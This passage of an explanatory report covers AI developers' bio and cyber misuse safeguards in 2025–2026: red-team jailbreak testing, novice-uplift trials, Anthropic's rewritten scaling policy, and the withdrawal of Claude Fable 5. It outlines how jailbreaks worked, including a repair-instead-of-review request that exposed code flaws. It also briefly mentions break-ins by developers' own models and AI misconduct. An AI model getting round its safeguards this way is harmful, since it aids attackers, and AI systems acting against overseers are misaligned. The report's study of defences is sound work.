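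All four companies sell chatbots in much the same market. If customers, investors and fear of bad publicity were enough to produce strong safeguards against weapons, the four companies' safeguards should have been more similar. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a defence that other developers already use, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the differences well either. The evidence fits well with the institute's view that company decisions drive them.

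Customers also have trouble rewarding a safeguard they can't see. A business can notice that a chatbot refuses its biologists' questions, but it can't easily find out whether a terrorist would need ten minutes or seven hours to get past the refusal. The institute's published results don't help, since they leave out the names. FAR.AI's results include them, and it suggests that governments could use its minimum standard when they buy AI systems.

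Market pressure may still have had some influence. A company that sells mainly to large businesses may have more to lose from a scandal over weapons than one with other customers. Safeguards may also take time to spread. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while the number in every other area stayed about the same or rose. xAI therefore seems to have strengthened its biological safeguards before the others, although FAR.AI's results don't show why.

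The other institutions in place by then don't explain the gap well either. Google had a framework with thresholds for CBRN weapons and had signed the EU code, and xAI had signed the code's safety chapter. These commitments were not enough to make their models hard to break in July 2026, shortly before the European Commission could enforce the rules. The strongest protection came from the two companies that had declared, before any law required it, that their models might help a novice make a biological weapon. This fits the earlier evidence that the frameworks mattered most where a company was willing to apply them to its own products.

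### Joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic

The institute's private work with developers shows more directly what testing changes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that British testers began attacking the company's biological safeguards in May 2025, two months before ChatGPT agent came out. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. The teams met about once a week. The testers reported flaws, OpenAI changed the system, and the testers tried again.

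They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI retrained parts of its classifiers, changed how it enforced its rules, and fixed product settings that had let harmful material bypass its checks altogether. Testing the complete product was especially useful for finding those settings.

By the end of the tests, the institute considered the full system substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they set off many warnings while developing them. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests, but in ordinary use the warnings would probably have got an attacker banned before the jailbreak was ready. The hours experts need to find a jailbreak can therefore understate how well a safeguard works against an outsider who has to start again with a new account.

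Anthropic gave British and American government testers several early versions of its classifiers, documents on their design, and live access to their scores. During critical periods it was in daily contact with the testers. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic doesn't name the new design, but it could be the exchange classifier described earlier, which reads a question and its answer together.

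Engineers spent time on these fixes, so the testing did move some resources. It is harder to judge how much of that work would have happened anyway. Some of the same flaws would probably have turned up in Anthropic's bounty or in the more than 5,000 hours of other tests that OpenAI ran on its biological safeguards. But the government testers had unusually deep access and combined security skills with knowledge of biology, and they found weaknesses serious enough to change the design of a system that other people had already attacked for thousands of hours. Beaumont counted dozens of vulnerabilities from the biosecurity work with the two companies.

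The testing probably had less influence on which harms the companies worked on. OpenAI and Anthropic had already chosen to protect against biological misuse, and the institute helped them do it better. The testing could also have shown them that they were neglecting other harms, and the ten-minute result for other harms was information of that kind. Neither company's account of the joint work mentions moving staff or computing power toward those harms as a result.

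The testing was voluntary, which limits what it can do about the weakest safeguards. A company that spends little on protection has less reason to invite experts to find the gaps. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to take part, since they can show the institute unfinished work without fear of bad press. It also removes most of the embarrassment that might push a careless company to improve.

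### Cyber safeguards in 2026

Most of the measurements that followed in 2026 concerned cyberattacks, where OpenAI was adding protections quickly. They partially test whether more work on safeguards makes jailbreaks take longer to find. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, it disclosed that the institute had needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final configuration because of a mistake in the version OpenAI supplied.

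OpenAI spent far more on its next model family. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by AI chips) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that would be $700,000, fourteen times the $50,000 top prize in OpenAI's biological bounty from July 2026. The best attack from this search originally succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI responded. OpenAI's cyber safeguards also blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and the company accepted more friction for harmless users as a result.

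The institute nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it knew about before the launch in July. The institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

This suggests that protection depends on the subject as well as the effort put into it. OpenAI uses the same basic design to monitor biology and cybersecurity. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitors caught 94.8% of the dangerous biological material but 80.6% of the dangerous cyber material. The comparison isn't exact, because the examples differed and OpenAI had worked on biology for longer. Still, the gap is what one would expect if harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in cybersecurity, where defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers.

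Test results for GPT-5.6 also depended heavily on the tester. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, in the same month that OpenAI published the institute's successful attacks. FAR.AI had left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and it lacked the institute's inside knowledge. OpenAI had also patched the jailbreaks the institute had found by then. A specialist can therefore jailbreak a model in an afternoon even when someone recombining public techniques cannot.

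The hours needed to break a safeguard are becoming harder to compare across years because attackers' tools are also improving. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools do work that used to take an expert's time, so a safeguard that takes six hours to break in 2026 may well be stronger than one that took six hours in 2025.

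OpenAI moved further in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate can't be converted into expert hours, but the change is large. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company strengthened its protections because Astra had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity in its framework, and that it checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. The threshold seems to have prompted the effort, while the jailbreaks that testers found helped determine what the engineers fixed.

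For open models, the UK AI Security Institute has started to look at protection that doesn't depend on a company's servers. In October 2026 it reported on protein-design models with openly downloadable weights. Removing dangerous material from their training data was effective and left useful abilities largely intact, but the protection might not last if somebody trained the model further.

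## Early 2026: Ambiguous uplift studies and rewritten thresholds

Developers put stronger safeguards on biology than on almost any other subject because they think AI could help someone start an epidemic. By early 2026 several research groups had tested part of this idea by giving AI models to people with little training in biology and comparing them with people who had only the internet. The models helped a great deal with written tasks and much less with laboratory work. In February 2026 Anthropic cited this ambiguity when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also dropped its commitment to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if its safeguards weren't ready.

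### Large gains on paper

In a study that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025, people without a scientific background wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The study tested a claim that Amodei recalls sceptics making in 2023, that language models added nothing to what people could find on Google.

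Multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less than 4.7. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the rate with AI would be about 34%. If 40% had, it would be about 76%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain on work done entirely at a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the participants weren't getting all the help available. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

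Based on Anthropic's own trials, in which experts grade plans for acquiring a bioweapon, Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This is an inference from the experts' grades, since nobody carried out the plans. In another Anthropic test, access to Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled the scores of people with PhDs in biology on a virus-reconstruction task. In a 2026 trial with newer models, biologists scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, though the graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

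### Small gains in the laboratory

METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into successful experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question so far.

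A study in the summer of 2025 gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. A random half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, as well as the internet. The participants received only safety training. Their core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy.

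Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a slight hindrance or a substantial help.

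The trial was too small to settle the question, because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The participants' complaints suggest why benchmark scores didn't carry over. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. People may get better at using models, and the models have improved. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps, none of which the trial required.

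The UK AI Security Institute is more positive about its own laboratory work, reporting that novices with a language model can succeed at hard tasks and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they could look for it. Even where the link appears, it is ambiguous evidence that the model helped, since a persistent person may both ask more questions and do better work.

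### Four kinds of weapon compared

A later study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), came from Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights. It is unusual because it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with one method. None of the 527 participants had more than a little relevant education. Some planned an attack with a pre-release AI model, some with only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

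Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as material uplift. The model had to improve a plan by at least 10% of the grading scale, the improvement had to be statistically significant, and both had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met this standard. Biology showed the least concerning uplift of the four domains.

This rule is demanding, so a model that falls short of it may still have helped. The result also covers only one model. But the comparison matters for setting priorities, because the model helped most with a radiological weapon, which is likely to kill far fewer people than an epidemic. Expected harm depends on both uplift and severity, so a small increase in the chance of an epidemic can outweigh a larger increase in the chance of a radiological attack.

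In response to the result, Amazon added training data aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content moderation. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers retested it. Without a test covering all four types of weapon, Amazon might have put that effort into biology, which gets more attention.

Newer systems may make trials of novices using chatbots for laboratory work less informative, because these trials don't measure what people can do with AI agents. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes agents that outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents can operate specialised biological AI tools, which makes the tools usable by novices and lets experts test far more designs.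 Agents could also help people remove the tools' safeguards.

### From uplift to the chance of an epidemic

Even a perfect measurement of uplift wouldn't give the probability of an attack, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025.

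The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their most advanced models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the smallest size the survey counted, that reduction would save about 850 lives a year on average.

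AI developers can't claim credit for all 850, because the experts judged the measures as a package. The screening half of that package was also far from ready. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and he notes that no federal rule required them to screen orders. Without effective screening, preventing harm depends more on AI safeguards, but those safeguards may also be easier to get around.

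GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model that combines historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk from lone attackers. In one scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. GovAI calculates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. The increase of 0.85 percentage points is the same size as the reduction in the expert survey, but the number of deaths is about 14 times larger because GovAI's figures imply an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. People who agreed on the probability could therefore still disagree widely about expected harm.

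Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts before anyone knew the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists were furthest off. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

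There is some reason to doubt these forecasts. The experts in the earlier survey had said the risk would rise to 1.5% if an AI model matched top virologists, yet when Parry and colleagues asked a different panel after o3 had done so, the median was still 0.3%. Either the two panels differed or people overestimate how much a single test score will change their estimates. The forecasters also disagreed widely. Before the trial results, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as high. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, which safeguards on a chatbot would do little to prevent.

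Biological misuse still probably causes more expected harm than most of the harms in the news. If AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk, it would cause 100 expected deaths a year at the smallest epidemic size in the surveys and 1,400 at the average implied by GovAI. In the earlier rough calculation for suicide, which also relied on invented rates, better answers would save between 6 and 62 lives a year. But a forecaster who starts at 0.005% and thinks AI doubles the risk would expect AI to add only five deaths a year from biology at the smallest epidemic size. The case for putting biology first rests mostly on how bad an epidemic could be, since nobody has yet measured a large uplift in the laboratory.

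### Motive, patience and the comparison with cyberattacks

All these estimates depend on how many people would try. Amodei argues that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do it rarely occur in the same person. Somebody with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a career, self-discipline and a lot to lose, while a person who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training. He worries that AI could give that person the skills of a trained biologist.

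Amodei says the best objection is that the same people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work and may not find disease an appealing weapon. Hong and colleagues' trial gives this some support, since even paid participants with a ready-made laboratory mostly failed within eight weeks.

Amodei replies that this is weak protection. Disturbed people's motives change unpredictably, and ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, will spend a long time preparing. Skilled people have occasionally turned to mass violence too. He mentions Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher thought to be behind the 2001 anthrax letters, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

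The risk depends heavily on how likely people who can make a dangerous pathogen are to try, which is unknown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI gives ten million more people this ability. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in a given year, the yearly chance of an attempt is about 1%. If each has a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance, it is 0.01%. We can't use history to tell which rate is closer to the truth, because until recently almost nobody with the motive had the ability. Amodei is right that a rare motive doesn't guarantee safety, but his argument doesn't establish which rate to believe.

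He finds it easier to rank biology above cyberattacks, which seldom kill people and which defenders have a better chance of keeping up with. A contagious disease spreads by itself, and defending against it requires quickly providing detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. Biology ranks first if the measure is deaths, but cyberattacks rank first if it is the probability of serious damage in the next year. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models in 2026 made that probability harder to ignore.

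### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

A threshold works best when tests can clearly show which side of it a model is on. By 2026 biology tests could no longer do this. In its February announcement of version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but by the time such a study finishes, stronger models are already available. Hong and colleagues, for example, finished their trial in August 2025 and published it on 18 February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

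The company had switched on the safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger. That was a weak argument outside the company, since it is hard to persuade a reluctant government with such an uncertain finding.

Anthropic said it also rewrote the policy because governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and because the policy's higher levels might require protection that no company could provide alone. One example was security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining the higher levels to be easy to meet would have undermined the policy's purpose.

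Uncertainty about bioweapons helps explain why thresholds failed to persuade others, but it doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Better studies might reduce that uncertainty, and the protections for the biology threshold had been affordable. The expensive requirements were still to come, mostly at levels of ability that Anthropic had never fully defined.

### What version 3.0 changed

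GovAI notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced this with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other recommends what the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, shows how the two lists differ for weapons.

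| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the level 3 safeguards, including classifiers, vetted access, red-teaming and bounties | Make a strong argument that users and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
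| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses; identify the most worrying routes and advise governments | Make a similar argument that also holds against well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |

Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation for known weapons. For new weapons, the recommendation calls for a higher standard, while Anthropic's plan mainly extends existing safeguards to more subjects. Such a gap could have stopped a release under the older policy, whereas the new one requires Anthropic to describe it publicly.

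It does so in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each must cover what the models can do, how someone might use them to cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. This is closer to estimating expected harm than the old test of whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also gives the company more room for judgement, because it can weigh benefits against risks, which the old test didn't allow.

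Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades its own progress. One goal is to develop red-teaming, probably with a lot of automation, that finds more than the hundreds of participants in its bounty program combined. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including misconduct by staff or by AI systems. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

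Outside reviewers must examine a risk report only if it covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model dangerous only in biology wouldn't trigger the requirement, even though biology is where Anthropic has the most reason to keep details secret. Reviewers get an almost complete copy, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their criticism. In February Anthropic said that its current models didn't yet require such a review, but that it was running pilots.

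### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July and described most of the changes in its log of updates. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated AI research and made it clearer that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Five weeks after publishing its roadmap goals, Anthropic also announced that it had met two of them. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security. The company sensibly replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, since launching a project is much easier than finishing one.

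Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. This partly fills the gap for biology, but such a review still depends on the trust choosing to request it.

In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Under version 3.4, a model reaches this threshold if it can replace the rare experts whose skills are now the main obstacle. This means that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use the model to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

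This wording specifies the attacker and the obstacle more precisely than the March 2025 threshold, which covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It is also hard to test. A trial would need the same kind of experts whose absence it was meant to simulate, and a null result with novices, like that of Hong and colleagues, would be weak evidence about a funded team. To meet this threshold, a model must be able to replace a specialist, whereas the threshold for known weapons requires only significant help. A model could therefore be very useful to a funded team for some time before it met this threshold.

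Anthropic's weapons thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons, which version 2.2 had covered. Its definition of catastrophe has also become more severe. In 2023 it meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and now the examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. These changes fit a ranking by severity. Severity alone is a risky guide to what a company should keep testing, because Amazon's researchers found their clearest uplift in one of the categories that Anthropic had removed.

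### Clauses that react to rivals

Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on with weak protection, those others would determine how fast AI develops, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges this hasn't happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

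OpenAI had prepared for something similar in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must judge that doing so won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had also reserved the right, in earlier versions of its policy, to revise key commitments if competitors didn't adhere to similar ones.

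OpenAI's clause keeps the requirement in place until a rival takes a specific action, while Anthropic removed the unconditional requirement before any rival had forced it to. In that respect, OpenAI's version is more binding, but its minimum standard is weak. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found that some leading models were easy to jailbreak, so a company could have better safeguards than its weakest rival and still have poor ones.

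Anthropic has kept a conditional commitment to delay. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic loses its lead. It has made other commitments that apply if it can be confident that other developers are following the industry recommendations. Neither condition will be easy to meet in a close race, and the first concerns automated AI research rather than biology.

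Reasoning about rivals can also lead each company to discount a risk that they create together. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models without safeguards, and together these raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by half a percentage point. If one company adds safeguards, attackers can use the other four models, so the risk hardly falls. Each company can truthfully say that its own contribution is close to zero, although the five together are responsible for the whole increase. Anthropic has put some limits on this argument. It must still report the absolute level of risk, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

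### The dispute over the commitment to pause

The main objection to the rewrite is that Anthropic gave up the most valuable part of the policy. The older versions could easily be read as a promise that would bind the company whatever its rivals did. The threat of a delayed launch had also helped get the bioweapon classifiers finished on time, whereas a company that misses a public goal faces embarrassment at most. And if every company will hold back only when its rivals do, none will hold back until one goes first.

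Anthropic can answer that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because the company could always rewrite it and did so before having to follow it at the higher levels. GovAI's point about perverse incentives also supports Anthropic's case, since staff may find it easier to report a danger candidly when doing so no longer triggers a pause. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even where the policy doesn't require it.

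Greater candour is a benefit, but a poor substitute for a deadline. A company can disclose in a risk report that its safeguards are too weak without giving anyone the power to delay the model. The policy now gives Anthropic less incentive to develop safeguards that don't exist yet. This objection is weaker for the safeguards that Anthropic had already built.

### Which spending survived

The rewrite left the bioweapon safeguards largely intact. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. They include classifiers, checks on users who get exemptions, red-teaming, bounties, monitoring for jailbreaks in circulation, and security controls. The commitment is in one way firmer than in May 2025, when Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards from Opus 4 if further tests put the model below the threshold. Under the new plan, keeping the safeguards doesn't depend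 on a conclusive test result.

The launch of Claude Fable 5, four months after the rewrite, supported the promise. Anthropic released the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, which placed a considerable burden on its users. A company that wanted to stop spending on biology would have used the ambiguous trial results as an excuse.

Much of the new work in the policy and roadmap addresses threats other than jailbreaks. The security research is meant to stop the best-resourced attackers from stealing models, which would then have no classifiers around them. The central records are meant to expose misbehavior by insiders and AI. Both could prevent severe harms, but neither makes jailbreaks harder to find, whereas the red-teaming goal does. Anthropic gives no budget or staff numbers for any of these plans, so outsiders can't tell whether the new work competes with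 existing work for resources.

The minimum standard for the classifiers is also modest. Anthropic promises they will be at least as robust as its "initial Constitutional Classifiers", a design it had already replaced with a better one by January 2026. Its promise to maintain or improve its protections should rule out a return to that standard, but the policy's only specific benchmark is a system that outsiders had broken several times.

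## June and July 2026: The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a leading model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on it after officials learned of one reported jailbreak, in which Amazon researchers got past its cyber safeguards. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the model, which it brought back on 1 July with a stricter classifier. By then, the company had found that much weaker models could spot the same software flaws.

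### An order without details

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity, and offered Fable 5 to the public. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from accessing either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

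The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specifics about the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). At that point the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, though Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. That was 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

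### What the jailbreak enabled

Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, to review Amazon's report. She summarised it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its repairs into scripts for testing the patches.

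Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker might use the same kind of request to look for weaknesses. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The jailbreak therefore added practically nothing to what an attacker could already do with the flaws in Amazon's report.

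That doesn't show what the same request would reveal in harder code. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. In other code, a stronger model might repair flaws that Haiku would miss, and so expose them. Anthropic said that the technique had not unlocked any of Mythos 5's distinctive abilities. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also reported that no outside research had yet got past the safeguards against hacking.

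Moussouris didn't consider the finding a jailbreak. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thought Anthropic couldn't remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes an article in The Atlantic in which Moussouris called the behaviour "the model working as intended" and said Anthropic wasn't paying her.

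### The government's reasons

According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report and another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 alarmed officials. They reasoned that if Americans could jailbreak the model within days of its launch, foreign adversaries could too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also discussed the finding with the White House by phone.

The other researcher's claim was public, but Anthropic told the news site SecurityWeek that the researcher had not jailbroken the safety systems. The researcher had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which doesn't switch off the separate classifiers.

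The officials addressed whether an adversary could get past the safeguards, but not what the adversary would gain. About 100 security professionals raised that second question in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They wrote that models like Mythos "are not uniquely good at these tasks" and that defenders already used several other models for the same work. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about AI models in general than about this jailbreak. CyberScoop also noted that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching flaws.

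Politics may have played a part. Democratic Senator Mark Warner said the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised questions about its motives. Kahn cites an Axios report that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic might have made matters worse by consulting her. Bove cites Politico's reporting that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

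There is still a reasonable case for acting quickly. Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Officials could not know within three days what a jailbreak of the related Fable 5 might allow. Anthropic itself applies stronger safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. A government that took the same approach to jailbreaks would restrict a model first and test it afterwards.

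Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published the same month, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, who wrote the proof, works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department. Since every model will have some jailbreaks, a workable recall rule has to separate the serious ones from the rest.

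### Four classes of cyber request

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic described four classes of cyber request that its classifiers try to tell apart.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
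| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; managing patches; repairing simple or known flaws | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. Whether high-risk work is a crime or a paid security test often depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a classifier can't determine either. These classifiers don't cover fraud and scams without malware, although Anthropic blocks some related requests with other classifiers.

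Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a safety margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and that danger begins at 60. If it blocks only at 60 and above, a jailbreak that makes requests look 15 points safer lets through everything below 75, including some dangerous requests. If it blocks at 40 and above, the same jailbreak lets through only requests below 55, none of them dangerous. But the lower threshold also blocks honest users' requests that score between 40 and 60.

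Before the government acted, Anthropic had given Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique a minor jailbreak, one that unlocked requests within the margin but not the dangerous requests beyond it. During the withdrawal, it worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

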